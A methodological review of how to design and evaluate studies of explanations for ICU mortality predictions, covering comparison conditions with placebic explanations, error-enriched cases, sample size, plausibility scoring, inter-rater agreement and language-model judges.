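DECIDE-AI, the main guidance for early live studies, is a checklist of 17 AI-specific and 10 general items. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues developed it with 151 experts and published it in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (2022). Under the checklist, clinicians who use a system are study participants, so researchers should describe them as carefully as they describe the patients. Researchers should also report how users' performance changes with experience, or explain why they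 did not measure this. A comparison group is optional because small early studies rarely have the power to show a benefit. The checklist has no item on interpretability or trust because the experts knew of no accepted way to measure either, so it offers little help with the main question in a study of explanations.

DECIDE-AI does not cover vignette studies, though their designers can borrow from it. Vasey and colleagues warn that following the checklist does not show that a study's methods are sound. Even so, the review *Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure* used it to assess the quality of the six eligible studies found among 5,987 citations. Another guideline, CONSORT-AI, applies to reports of clinical trials. According to *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*, it covers the analysis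 of error cases, which matters more for testing explanations.

### What raters know before they judge

Raters who know that a patient died may find the reasons for a high predicted risk more convincing than they would have on the first day. For the invented 78-year-old with a predicted risk of 46%, the lactate of 4.8 may look like an obvious warning to raters who know the patient died, while the same list of reasons may look alarmist to raters who know the patient went home. Clinicians at the bedside don't know the outcome, so researchers should withhold it until the raters have finished.

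Raters have to see the prediction to judge whether an explanation supports it. But to measure how much the prediction changed a rater's own estimate, researchers need to record that estimate first. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* used this before-and-after design with 50 American physicians, who proposed how to manage a patient with chest pain. However, committing to an answer first may make people more attached to it than they would be on a ward where the prediction is already on the screen.

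Researchers can also hide part of a study's purpose. The 50 physicians knew the study was about AI advice, but not that the researchers were also varying the patient's race and sex. In a study of mortality explanations, researchers could tell clinicians that the explanations vary without revealing that some contain no reasons.

### Comparison conditions

Four conditions separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effects of everything that comes with it.

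| Condition | What the clinician sees | What the difference from the row above measures |
|---|---|---|
| No model | The patient's data | Nothing; this is unaided judgement |
| Prediction only | The data and "46%" | The effect of the prediction |
| Prediction with an uninformative explanation | The same, plus text that gives no reasons | The effect of having some text |
| Prediction with a real explanation | The same, plus equally long text that gives the reasons | The effect of the reasons |

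If a study compares only unaided clinicians with clinicians who see both a prediction and an explanation, any benefit of the prediction will seem to come from the explanation. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the model's prediction and 88.5% with a prediction and a highlighted image. The highlighted image therefore added at most 0.8 percentage points, a difference that was not statistically significant. It would have seemed to add 6 points if the experiment had not included the prediction-only condition.

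*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a vignette study of acute respiratory failure by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, avoided this problem. The Hospitalist reports that 226 clinicians saw predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. Nagendran and colleagues added a different control, which showed the doses that other doctors had given to similar patients. This helps to distinguish the influence of a model from that of any extra information.

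### Why uninformative explanations are needed

If clinicians accept a prediction more often when it comes with a paragraph of explanation, they may have found the reasons convincing. They may also have trusted the model more because it offered any justification at all, or spent longer on the case because there was more to read. A study with only the second and fourth conditions would give the same result whichever of these happened.

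A placebic explanation is a justification that gives no real reason. The idea comes from an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, in which a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library copier. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) report in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* that, when the request was small, 60% of people agreed if the researcher gave no reason, 94% if the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93% if the reason was only "because I have to make copies".

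Eiband and colleagues then tested a diet app on 30 people, who used it to plan meals for a mother who disliked salad. The app recommended a salad for lunch. None of the ten people who saw no explanation chose it. Four of the ten who saw a real explanation did, as did four of the ten who saw a placebic one, which said that the recommendation was best because the algorithm had calculated it. Groups of ten are too small to rule out chance, and nobody's health was at stake. Still, a study without the placebic group could have attributed the difference to the real explanation's content.

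In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in which language models judged narrative explanations of electricity forecasts. Mean confidence on a five-point scale was 3.81 without a narrative, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with one written for a different week. Accuracy hardly differed. They conclude that the presence of text raised confidence, though the rise with the wrong narrative narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051). Human clinicians may respond differently from language models.

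Such controls were rare for a long time. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) found that most studies compared an explanation with no explanation, and *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) still criticises this practice.

A real explanation could also beat a poor placebo only because the placebo made people's judgments worse. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), people learning to predict how a model would classify images did worse with uninformative highlights than with none. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. A study therefore needs a prediction-only condition as well as a placebo, to show whether the placebo did harm.

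For the invented patient, a narrative borrowed from another case would be a bad choice, because it might mention a normal lactate and the clinician would see the contradiction. A better placebo is vague but true. These two texts are each 24 words long:

- Real: "The model puts the risk at 46%, mainly because lactate is high, urine output is low, the patient is 78 and norepinephrine is running."
- Uninformative: "The model puts the risk at 46% because it combined the patient's blood tests, vital signs, age and treatments from the first 24 hours."

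The second text reveals what kinds of data the model uses. Researchers can control for this by giving every group that information in the instructions.

### Why some predictions must be wrong

If every prediction in a study is correct, a clinician who accepts them all without thinking gets a perfect score, so an explanation that encourages blind acceptance looks helpful. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only correct advice, to keep the study short. Its researchers acknowledge that agreeing with incorrect advice has different implications.

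Researchers first have to decide what counts as a wrong mortality prediction, because one patient's outcome cannot show whether the prediction was wrong. One solution is to create an error, for example by changing a lactate value from 4.8 to 48, and then show clinicians the model's new prediction with its explanation.

Researchers usually need an error-enriched set of cases, in which the AI is wrong more often than it would be in practice. If one prediction in ten is wrong, a session of 20 cases contains about two errors, which is too few to measure anyone's overreliance. In *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, for example, physicians received 16 vignettes, and for eight of them the AI's list of possible diagnoses omitted the correct one.

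Enrichment distorts any overall score. In an invented example, clinicians accept 90% of correct predictions and 40% of wrong ones without an explanation, and 95% and 55% with one. A decision counts as right if the clinician accepts a correct prediction or rejects a wrong one.

| Share of predictions that are wrong | Right decisions without explanation | Right decisions with explanation |
|---|---|---|
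| 50% | 75% | 70% |
| 10% | 87% | 90% |

The same explanation lowers the overall score in the enriched study but would raise it in practice. Researchers should therefore report responses to correct and wrong predictions separately, as *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends. Readers can then weight the two results by the model's error rate in their own unit and the harm each kind of mistake does.

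People behave differently when errors are common, and separate reporting doesn't correct for this. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites research in which people monitoring an automated system detected a larger share of its failures when it failed more often. An enriched study may therefore underestimate how often clinicians would accept a wrong prediction from a model that is usually right.

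The proportion of patients who die can cause a similar distortion. Radiologists in the breast-screening study missed more cancers in routine work, where cancer was rare, than in a laboratory set where it was common. Pooling several people's judgements may not help. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) varied how common targets were in sets of images and found that groups missed even more targets than individuals did when only 10% of images contained one.

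Researchers can tell participants about the enrichment. The readers in *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* knew that about half of the lesions were malignant, which was meant to stop them from applying the wrong threshold. But clinicians who know that half of a model's predictions are wrong will be more suspicious of the model than they would be at work. Disclosing the death rate may not have this effect.

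### How many clinicians a study needs

Suppose researchers want to detect a rise in overreliance from 40% of wrong predictions to 55%. They accept a 5% risk of a false positive and want an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size. If every judgement were independent, the number needed in each arm would be

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.55 × 0.45) / (0.55 − 0.40)² ≈ 170

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%.

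But judgements by the same clinician are not independent, since some people are more trusting than others. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in judgements that comes from such differences between people. The design effect is the factor by which they increase the number of judgements needed:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of wrong-prediction cases per clinician and ρ is the intraclass correlation. With 10 cases and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The study then needs 170 × 2.8 = 476 judgements per arm, or 48 clinicians.

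| Wrong predictions per clinician | Design effect | Judgements per arm | Clinicians per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.8 | 306 | 62 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 476 | 48 |
| 20 | 4.8 | 816 | 41 |
| 40 | 8.8 | 1,496 | 38 |

Adding cases soon stops helping, because the study needs at least 170 × 0.2 = 34 clinicians per arm however many cases each one judges. Two arms of 48 require 96 people, more than the 86 Nagendran and colleagues recruited, and a third arm for the uninformative explanation brings the total to 144. Clinicians must also judge correct predictions, so if a third of the predictions are wrong, a session with 10 wrong predictions needs 30 cases. That would take about 40 minutes at the pace of Nagendran and colleagues' doctors.

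The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption, so researchers should check it in a pilot. The calculation also ignores differences between cases. One unusually persuasive explanation among the ten could produce much of the effect, so the result might not hold for other patients. A mixed-effects model can allow for variation between cases as well as between clinicians, but the study still needs varied cases.

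### Within-person designs and order effects

In a within-person design, each clinician judges some cases with the explanation and others without it. A trusting clinician raises acceptance in both conditions, so differences between people largely cancel out. If the explanation affects everyone about equally, the study needs 170 × (1 − 0.2) = 136 judgements per condition. If each clinician judges five wrong predictions per condition, 28 clinicians are enough in total, instead of 96. The study needs more clinicians if the explanation sways some much more than others.

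Clinicians who work through every condition improve as they get used to the task, and later they tire. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* notes that wartime radar operators became worse at detecting targets within a 30-minute session. If everyone sees the explained cases last, practice or fatigue can look like an effect of the explanation. The neurosurgeons in the brain-scan experiment went through the three conditions in sequence, so even the gain of 0.8 points might come from practice.

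Nagendran and colleagues dealt with this by giving every doctor the same four practice cases, then varying the order of the remaining 12. Half of the doctors saw a given patient under one study condition and half under another, so nobody judged the same patient twice. Researchers should also spread the wrong predictions through the session, because a clinician who sees three errors at the start may distrust everything that follows.

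Varying the order does not remove carry-over, in which one condition changes how people respond to the next. Someone who has read several explanations may learn that the model relies heavily on lactate and use that knowledge to judge later predictions shown without explanations, which would make the explanations seem less useful than they are. Researchers can check for carry-over by comparing the conditions in only the first half of the session, but this loses much of the statistical advantage.

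Uninformative explanations are especially vulnerable to carry-over. A clinician who has just read "lactate is high and urine output is low" will notice that the next text gives no reasons, and may become suspicious of the model or of the study. Giving the real and uninformative explanations to separate groups is safer, but requires more clinicians.

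## Measuring plausibility

Researchers need to score plausibility before they can compare different kinds of explanation. Clinicians can rate a whole explanation, mark each factor in it, or name the factors they would have expected. Researchers can also leave clinicians out and check the explanation against written rules, or have a language model rate it. These methods can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, so a plausibility score means little unless the reader knows how it was measured.

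### Rating a whole explanation

With an agreement scale, clinicians read a statement such as "This explanation makes medical sense" and choose a number from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The usual score is the mean:

P = (1 / nr) × Σ x_ij

where x_ij is the rating that clinician j gives to explanation i, n is the number of explanations and r is the number of clinicians. A mean of 3 can come from clinicians who all find an explanation middling, or from an even split between 1s and 5s, so researchers should also report how the ratings spread. One clinician's 4 may also be another's 5. The CLIX-M checklist uses four points instead of five, which removes the neutral option but not this problem.

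Written descriptions of each point on the scale can help. In *TRIAGE*, Jang, Chu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write a case for an ICU patient's survival and a case for death, then give a probability. Two clinicians used a scale with such descriptions to rate 120 rationales for 30 ICU stays, without knowing which patients had died.

| Criterion | What it covers | Score of 5 | Score of 1 |
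|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Fit between the rationale and the model's prediction | No contradictions | Fundamentally contradicts the prediction |
| Correctness | Medical validity of the knowledge and reasoning | Entirely accurate | Largely or entirely incorrect |
| Helpfulness | How far it helps towards the correct diagnosis | Strongly supports the correct prediction and adds insight | Contributes nothing meaningful |

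Correctness is the closest of the three to plausibility. The description of helpfulness is flawed because raters who don't know the outcome can't tell whether a rationale supports the correct prediction. They probably rated how informative the rationale seemed.

The clinicians compared four kinds of rationale. GPT-5.1, a general-purpose model with no special training for the task, had a mean correctness rating of 4.60, and TRIAGE had 4.35. A version of TRIAGE that gave arguments for only one outcome had 4.32. Feature attributions from a different mortality model, turned into text, had 3.43. GPT-5.1 wrote the best-rated rationales but made worse predictions than TRIAGE. On the full test data, its area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a model picks out the patients who die, was 49.3%, compared with 59.0% for TRIAGE.

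Clinicians can give a low correctness rating to an explanation that is faithful to the model. In one of Jang and colleagues' cases, the attributions listed a very high white blood cell count and a high blood urea nitrogen (often a sign of failing kidneys) as reasons to expect survival. The researchers present this as a weakness of the attributions, but the attributions may have accurately described a model that had learned something odd. A clinician rating medical correctness would give a low score whether the problem was in the attributions or the model.

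### Marking each factor

A rating of the whole explanation doesn't show which part a clinician doubted. In item-by-item annotation, the clinician marks each factor as plausible (1) or implausible (0), and the score is the share of factors that pass:

P_items = (1 / k) × Σ a_i

where k is the number of factors and a_i is the mark for factor i. Researchers can also give more weight to the factors that mattered more to the model:

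P_weighted = Σ (|φ_i| × a_i) / Σ |φ_i|

where |φ_i| is the size of the factor's SHAP share, ignoring its sign.

For the invented 78-year-old with a predicted risk of 46%, suppose a clinician accepts lactate, urine output, age and norepinephrine, but rejects the claim that an oxygen saturation of 91% lowered the risk. The unweighted score is 4/5 = 0.80. The weighted score is higher, at 1.93/2.03 = 0.95, because oxygen saturation had the smallest share. The weighted score is better for judging whether the main reasons make sense. The unweighted score is more sensitive to small oddities, which may be the first sign of an error in the data.

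Each question should state the direction of a feature's effect, because a clinician may agree that oxygen saturation is relevant to the risk of death but reject the direction given in the explanation.

Item-by-item marks don't capture how the factors fit together or what the explanation leaves out, so an explanation that listed only the patient's age would score 1.0. The method also takes more of the clinicians' time, since 30 explanations with five factors each require 150 marks from every rater.

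### Overlap with a clinician's own list

Clinicians who read an explanation before judging it may find it convincing partly because it put the idea in their heads. To avoid this, researchers can ask them to name the most important factors before they see the explanation, then compare the two lists. One measure is the Jaccard overlap that Zhu and colleagues used to compare a language model's factors with SHAP's:

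J = |M ∩ C| / |M ∪ C|

Here M is the model's list of top factors and C is the clinician's. For the invented patient, the model's top three are lactate, urine output and age. If a clinician picks lactate, urine output and norepinephrine, the lists share two of the four factors named, so the overlap is 0.5.

An explanation can be plausible despite low overlap. The clinician who left out age would probably accept it as a reason for a high risk. The two lists can also name the same problem in different words, such as "creatinine" in the model's list and "kidney failure" in the clinician's. Conversely, the formula counts a match when both lists contain oxygen saturation, even if the value lowered the model's predicted risk and the clinician found it alarming.

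Some overlap occurs by chance. If a model has 18 inputs and two people each pick three at random, the mean overlap is about 0.11. Researchers should therefore report the chance level for their own set of inputs, along with how much clinicians' lists overlap with one another. An overlap of 0.4 between model and clinician, out of a maximum of 1.0, is not poor if two intensive care doctors also reach only 0.4.

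### Checking against clinical rules

Rules can replace the clinician's judgement when researchers want to score many explanations. Chandrasekaran and colleagues checked the claims in each narrative from NEURON, their system for predicting death in ICU patients with heart failure, against clinical thresholds and the direction in which each factor should move the risk. Their score is

C_plaus = (1 / m) × Σ s_j

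where m is the number of claims and s_j is the score for claim j. A claim scores 1.0 if it agrees with the rules, 0.6 if it partly agrees, 0.5 if it mentions a factor neutrally and 0 if it contradicts the rules.

Suppose a language model writes this about the invented patient: "A lactate of 4.8 mmol/L, a urine output of 600 mL and an age of 78 raise the risk. Norepinephrine is running. An oxygen saturation of 91% raises the risk further." NEURON's table of thresholds has no entry for lactate, so this example adds a rule that high lactate raises the risk. The table treats an age of 65 or more as a risk factor and an oxygen saturation of 91% or less as abnormal. Its limit for urine output is 0.5 mL per kilogram per hour, and 600 mL a day is below that for anyone who weighs more than 50 kg.

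The claims about lactate, urine output, age and oxygen saturation agree with the rules and each score 1. The norepinephrine claim scores 0.5 because the narrative doesn't state whether the drug raises or lowers the risk, so the average is 0.90. But the oxygen saturation claim misreports the model, in which a saturation of 91% slightly lowered the predicted risk. An accurate claim would contradict the rules and score 0, reducing the average to 0.70.

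Two other measures from the NEURON study compare the narrative with the SHAP shares rather than with the rules. SHAP-mass coverage is the share of the total attribution that belongs to factors the narrative mentions. Narrative completeness is the share of factors for which the narrative gives the right name, value and direction. The table shows all three measures for versions of the narrative that differ only in how they treat oxygen saturation.

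| What the narrative says about oxygen saturation | Rule-based plausibility | SHAP-mass coverage | Narrative completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| It raised the risk (false) | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| It slightly lowered the risk (true) | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Nothing | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.60 |

The false narrative scores highest on plausibility and the true one lowest, with the narrative that leaves the factor out in between. Coverage can't distinguish the false narrative from the true one because it ignores direction, and only completeness favours the true one.

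In the NEURON study, the narratives scored 0.683 for rule-based plausibility and 0.718 for completeness, despite their high SHAP-mass coverage. If the rules came from the same table of thresholds that the language model received, the plausibility score partly measures how well the model copied that table.

Rules also leave out clinical context. Under a rule that a low coma score raises the risk of death, that factor would count as plausible even for the sedated child in the Pittsburgh example. Researchers can add exceptions only for cases they foresee.

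Zhu and colleagues also scored the explanations from their single prompt and four-step pipeline on what they call guideline grounding and several other automated measures.

| Measure | Single prompt | Four-step pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Guideline grounding | 0.143 | 0.762 |
| Overlap with the top three SHAP factors | 0.171 | 0.077 |
| Direction consistent with the predicted risk | 92.9% | 78.6% |
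| Use of the patient's specific values | 0.143 | 0.236 |
| Plausibility | 0.671 | 0.700 |

The rise in guideline grounding is too large to attribute to chance, even with 14 cases, but a rise was likely because one of the pipeline's four steps was to apply guidelines. The other differences are less certain. Direction consistency, for instance, fell from 13 cases to 11. Zhu and colleagues don't explain how they scored plausibility, so its small rise is hard to interpret. Both designs used llama3.2:3b, a small language model, and a larger one might follow the guidelines and the predicted risk more reliably.

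### Agreement between raters

If two clinicians give very different ratings to the same explanation, the average depends heavily on who took part. Researchers therefore report how well raters agree. For categories such as "plausible" and "implausible", the usual statistic is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed proportion of items on which two raters agree and p_e is the proportion expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each category. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

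In this invented example, two clinicians each mark 100 factors. They agree on 88 of them in both scenarios.

| | Most factors seem plausible | Half seem plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Both say plausible | 85 | 44 |
| Both say implausible | 3 | 44 |
| They disagree, equally in each direction | 12 | 12 |
| Observed agreement | 88% | 88% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 84% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.27 | 0.76 |

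Kappa is low in the first scenario because two clinicians who called nearly everything plausible would agree most of the time without looking closely. Studies of plausibility often have this problem, since most factors in a reasonable mortality model make sense. Adding implausible factors to the test would show whether the raters can recognise them. For scales with several points, researchers can use weighted kappa, in which a disagreement between 4 and 5 counts less than one between 1 and 5.

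Researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC) for numerical ratings. In the sample-size calculation it measured differences between clinicians, but here it measures how much of the variation comes from real differences between explanations:

ICC = V_e / (V_e + V_r + V_x)

Suppose the variance in ratings is 0.10 between explanations (V_e), 0.15 from some raters being stricter than others (V_r), and 0.25 from everything else (V_x). The ICC for a single rater is 0.10/0.50 = 0.20, which is poor. Some researchers leave out V_r because they care only whether raters put the explanations in the same order, and this raises the ICC to 0.10/0.35 = 0.29. Averaging the ratings of four clinicians divides both V_r and V_x by four, so the ICC for the average, with V_r included, is 0.10/(0.10 + 0.10) = 0.50. An ICC is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers say which version they used.

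In Jang and colleagues' study, the single-rater ICC was 0.61 for helpfulness, 0.35 for consistency and 0.11 for correctness. The ICC for correctness can understate agreement here because one of the two clinicians gave the top score to 87.5% of the rationales, which left little variation between explanations. Gwet's AC2, which is more reliable when most ratings fall in one category, was 0.59. The clinicians also differed in strictness, with mean ratings of 3.72 and 4.51. Adjusting for this did not change the order of the four kinds of rationale, but GPT-5.1's lead over TRIAGE came entirely from one clinician, so a third rater could have changed which came first.

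Raters can agree closely and still be wrong, because clinicians who lack the same piece of information may accept the same misleading factor. Low agreement can be informative. If nurses consistently doubt a factor that doctors accept, averaging the two groups' ratings hides that difference, which is the most useful result.

### Replacing one clinician with a classifier

Because clinicians' time is expensive, researchers were already using software in place of clinicians to judge explanations in 2021. Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze (2021), in *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*, studied a model that assigns diagnosis and procedure codes to ICU discharge summaries and does not predict mortality. Each explanation was an excerpt of about 14 words from the summary. In an earlier study by Mullenbach and colleagues, one clinician read four such excerpts for each of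 100 examples and marked the informative ones.

Wood-Doughty and colleagues developed a new way to explain the codes. They trained a simple linear model to imitate the original one, then took excerpts from the words with the largest weights. The clinician had never seen these excerpts, and the researchers didn't ask a clinician to rate them. They trained a classifier on the old labels to predict whether the clinician would have called an excerpt informative. The classifier used numerical representations of the words in the excerpt and in the code's description.

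The classifier agreed with the clinician on 67.2% of the excerpts it had not seen. The clinician had called about 42% informative, so always answering "not informative" would have been right about 58% of the time. The classifier reached 67.2% only when it had learned from the clinician's labels for other excerpts in the same example. When the researchers held out whole examples, accuracy fell to 60.6%, only slightly above the 58% baseline.

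According to this classifier's labels, the new method produced informative excerpts for 65 of 99 summaries, compared with 48 for the original model's own highlights. The difference was statistically significant if every predicted label was correct. To allow for the classifier's uncertainty, the researchers drew labels at random according to its probabilities. This gave overlapping 95% intervals of 39 to 59 for the new method and 34 to 52 for the original, so the advantage was no longer clear.

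The classifier also had no access to the rest of the patient's record, so it could learn which words tend to go with which codes, but not whether an excerpt was a good reason for a particular patient's code. Because the labels came from only one clinician, nobody could tell how many of the classifier's errors came from inconsistent labeling.

### Language-model judges

Researchers can use a language model as a judge without training it on clinicians' labels. They give it the explanation, usually with the patient's data, and instructions that describe what to rate. The model returns a score, and researchers often repeat the process and average the scores. They can score thousands of explanations this way, but each score is the model's estimate of what a clinician would think.

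Chandrasekaran and colleagues used one language model, qwen2.5:14b-instruct, to write NEURON's narratives and another, gpt-oss:20b, to judge them, so that neither would rate its own writing. For plausibility, the second model rated whether a clinician would find each explanation medically sensible and coherent. SHAP output scored 0.707 and the narratives scored 0.852. The gap was much wider for sensemaking, at 0.270 and 0.793, but that criterion included building an interpretive narrative, so a list of factors was unlikely to score well.

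The 30 runs behind each average used the same patient data, so the 95% interval of 0.826 to 0.877 for the narratives' plausibility reflects variation between repeated runs of the models, not between patients. Chandrasekaran and colleagues said their next step was to survey clinicians, but no results seem to have appeared by early October 2026.

Jang and colleagues compared language-model judges with clinicians. They first gave GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash the same criteria as the two clinicians, but the resulting scores barely distinguished the kinds of rationale. They then switched to IDEA, a 10-point tool for assessing the reasoning in medical students' admission notes. On 1,000 ICU mortality cases, TRIAGE's rationales averaged 7.7. The attributions averaged 4.0 as plain text and 6.7 after GPT-5.1 had interpreted them.

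In all 30 cases that the clinicians also rated, they and the judges agreed that TRIAGE was more consistent and more helpful than the plain-text attributions, and in 28 they agreed that it was more correct. But the judges preferred TRIAGE to these attributions in every case, so a program that always answered "TRIAGE" would have agreed with the clinicians just as often. A harder test would have been to compare TRIAGE with GPT-5.1's own rationales, where the clinicians' ratings were close.

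There are also reasons to expect the judges to favour TRIAGE. GPT-5.1, one of the three judges, wrote the example rationales from which TRIAGE learned, so it was rating text modelled on its own. IDEA also gives points for explaining alternative diagnoses, and TRIAGE's main feature is arguing for both outcomes. Jang and colleagues present the judges' scores only as a proxy that cannot replace evaluation by clinicians.

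*Enhancing large language model clinical support information with machine learning risk* (Yeh, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found the closest agreement between clinicians and language-model judges. GPT-4o used ICU patients' data, a predicted risk of death and SHAP values to write reports that interpreted the risk and recommended tests and treatment. Six clinicians, working in panels of three, rated 90 reports on 25 items worth up to 100 points in total. The judges, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rated the same reports three times each.

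These ratings cover much more than plausibility. According to *The IMPACT framework for evaluating generative AI in critical care*, a group in Taiwan began developing the criteria in 2024, drawing on earlier tools such as DISCERN, which assesses written health information for patients. IMPACT's six areas include how comprehensive and applicable a report is, so a report could lose points for omitting a follow-up plan even if its account of the risk was entirely plausible.

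The ICC was 0.836 among the clinicians, 0.975 between the clinicians' average and o3-mini, and 0.979 between the clinicians' average and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models agreed with the clinicians' average better than the clinicians agreed with one another, partly because averaging removes much of the individual clinicians' inconsistency.

The choice of reports probably matters more, because the 90 reports came from three prompts of very different quality, 30 from each. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet later scored reports on 120 other patients, the averages for the three prompts were 69.8, 77.6 and 89.8, and scores for the same prompt varied by only 2 or 3 points. Differences between prompts therefore accounted for about 92% of the variance. If the original 90 reports had a similar spread, two raters who agreed on the average for each prompt would reach an ICC of about 0.96 for their combined ratings,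 even if their scores within each prompt were unrelated. The reported figures show that the judges can tell a poor prompt from a good one, but provide little evidence about whether a judge can pick the better of two similar reports.

Yeh and colleagues nevertheless used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the only judge when measuring small differences. Adding the predicted risk and SHAP values raised the average score by 1.4 points with the simplest prompt, 5.3 with a more detailed one and 1.2 with a five-turn conversation. All three gains were statistically significant, but nobody checked whether clinicians would notice a difference of 1.2 points out of 100. In a comparison of eight language models, GPT-5 mini scored highest, at 96.0, with reports about three times as long as GPT-4o's. A judge that rewards comprehensiveness may give high scores to reports that are longer than a doctor wants to read during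 a shift. The researchers also warn that model judges may give similar scores because they were trained on similar data, not because they judge as clinicians would.

None of these studies tested the leading language models of late 2026. NEURON and the study by Zhu and colleagues used small models that can run on local computers, and the models that Yeh and colleagues used as judges date from early 2025. The errors and biases of these models don't show how well current ones would do. Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that the choice of model matters a great deal. In some runs, a smaller model, gemma3:4b, wrongly included dobutamine and dopamine among the drugs the patient was receiving.

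A better judge model might predict clinicians' ratings more accurately, but neither it nor a clinician could detect an unfaithful explanation without the SHAP shares or access to the mortality model. Researchers could test this by altering one factor in each of several otherwise similar narratives, then comparing how often clinicians and judge models detect the change with and without the shares.

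## Measuring sensemaking

A plausibility rating measures how sensible an explanation seems to a clinician at one moment. Sensemaking is the process of building and revising an account of a situation from incomplete cues, and it can go badly even when the explanation seems sensible. A doctor who sees a high lactate, a low urine output and a 46% risk of death may settle at once on septic shock, in which an infection causes blood pressure to collapse. Another may start with the same idea but look for evidence against it. Both might rate the explanation 4 out of 5, so researchers have to record what the doctors do as well as how they rate it. Researchers can use two theories to decide what to look for, one from the organisational theorist Karl Weick and one from the psychologist Gary Klein.

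### Weick: an account good enough to act on

*Organizing and the Process of Sensemaking* (Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld, 2005) describes sensemaking as turning circumstances into a situation that people can put into words and act on. Much of it happens in retrospect. Weick (2020) quotes a definition in which people develop "plausible images that rationalize what people are doing". For example, a nurse who has already called the doctor may find more in the chart to justify the call.

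Weick lists seven properties of sensemaking. Kaur, Adar and colleagues (2022), in *Sensible AI*, derived a claim about explanations of models from each one.

| Weick's property | What it means | Kaur and colleagues' claim |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | People interpret events in ways that protect their view of themselves | Given several explanations, people adopt those that support their identity |
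| Social context | A real or imagined audience shapes what people conclude | An explanation's effect depends on the social setting |
| Retrospect | People find meaning by looking back | Giving an explanation before people have had time to reflect harms sensemaking |
| Enactment | People's actions create part of the situation they then interpret | The order in which people see explanations affects what they understand |
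| Ongoing activity | People are always in the middle of something, and interruptions cause emotion | That emotion changes what people take from an explanation |
| Extracted cues | People build a larger account from a few details they notice | Highlighting different details leads to different understandings |
| Plausibility over accuracy | People look for an account that is good enough to act on | People who have plausible explanations are not inclined to search for the accurate one |

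The last property matters most for mortality explanations. Weick's reasoning is that people have more information than they can take in, need to filter it to act, and can't tell at the time whether their perceptions will turn out to be accurate. He does not mean that they are careless. A doctor whose patient's blood pressure is falling has to start treatment before having a complete account of what is happening.

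Kaur and colleagues illustrate the danger with a model that detects COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Its heat map highlights the lungs, but also areas near the edge of the image that differ according to how the X-ray was taken. Those areas predict the diagnosis in the training data, so the model has learned a spurious correlation. A radiologist who notices the odd highlights might decide that the patient was coughing and couldn't keep still. Because this explanation seems to fit the heat map, the radiologist would then have no reason to look further and would miss the fault in the model.

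The radiologist is hypothetical, and Kaur and colleagues ran no experiment. They point out that their examples don't show that Weick's properties caused anything. Their claims are therefore hypotheses, but some could be tested on mortality explanations. To test the claim about retrospect, researchers could ask half the clinicians to write down their own reasons for the predicted risk before seeing the explanation, then compare how many in each half notice a planted fault.

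### Klein: fitting data to a frame

Klein, Moon and Hoffman (2006) observe in *Making Sense of Sensemaking 2* that people trying to make sense of events always begin with some viewpoint, however minimal. They call this viewpoint a frame. In medicine, the frame is often a provisional diagnosis. *Data-Frame Theory*, a short summary on Gary Klein's website, defines sensemaking as fitting data into a frame and fitting a frame around the data. For example, a high lactate may make a doctor think of shock, and the idea of shock then makes urine output worth checking.

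People often choose a frame because of one or two early details, then elaborate it by adding data that fit. When something doesn't fit, they may question the frame, compare it with another, replace it, or preserve it by explaining the detail away. Experts follow much the same steps as novices but have more frames to choose from and know more about how each situation tends to develop.

Preserving a frame is sometimes right. If a patient who otherwise looks well has a recorded lactate of 48, a typing error is more likely than a catastrophe. But clinicians risk dismissing any inconvenient finding as an error in the same way.

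Weick's theory explains why a clinician might stop at the first plausible account of a patient. Klein's theory is easier to turn into a coding scheme, because steps such as questioning a frame or explaining away a detail often appear in what people say and which data they request.

### Five ways to observe sensemaking

In a think-aloud study, clinicians say what they are thinking as they work through a case. Researchers transcribe the recording, divide it into segments and give each one a code, such as "questions the first account". Two people should code the same transcripts independently so that the researchers can report a kappa, which measures how well the two agreed before settling their differences.

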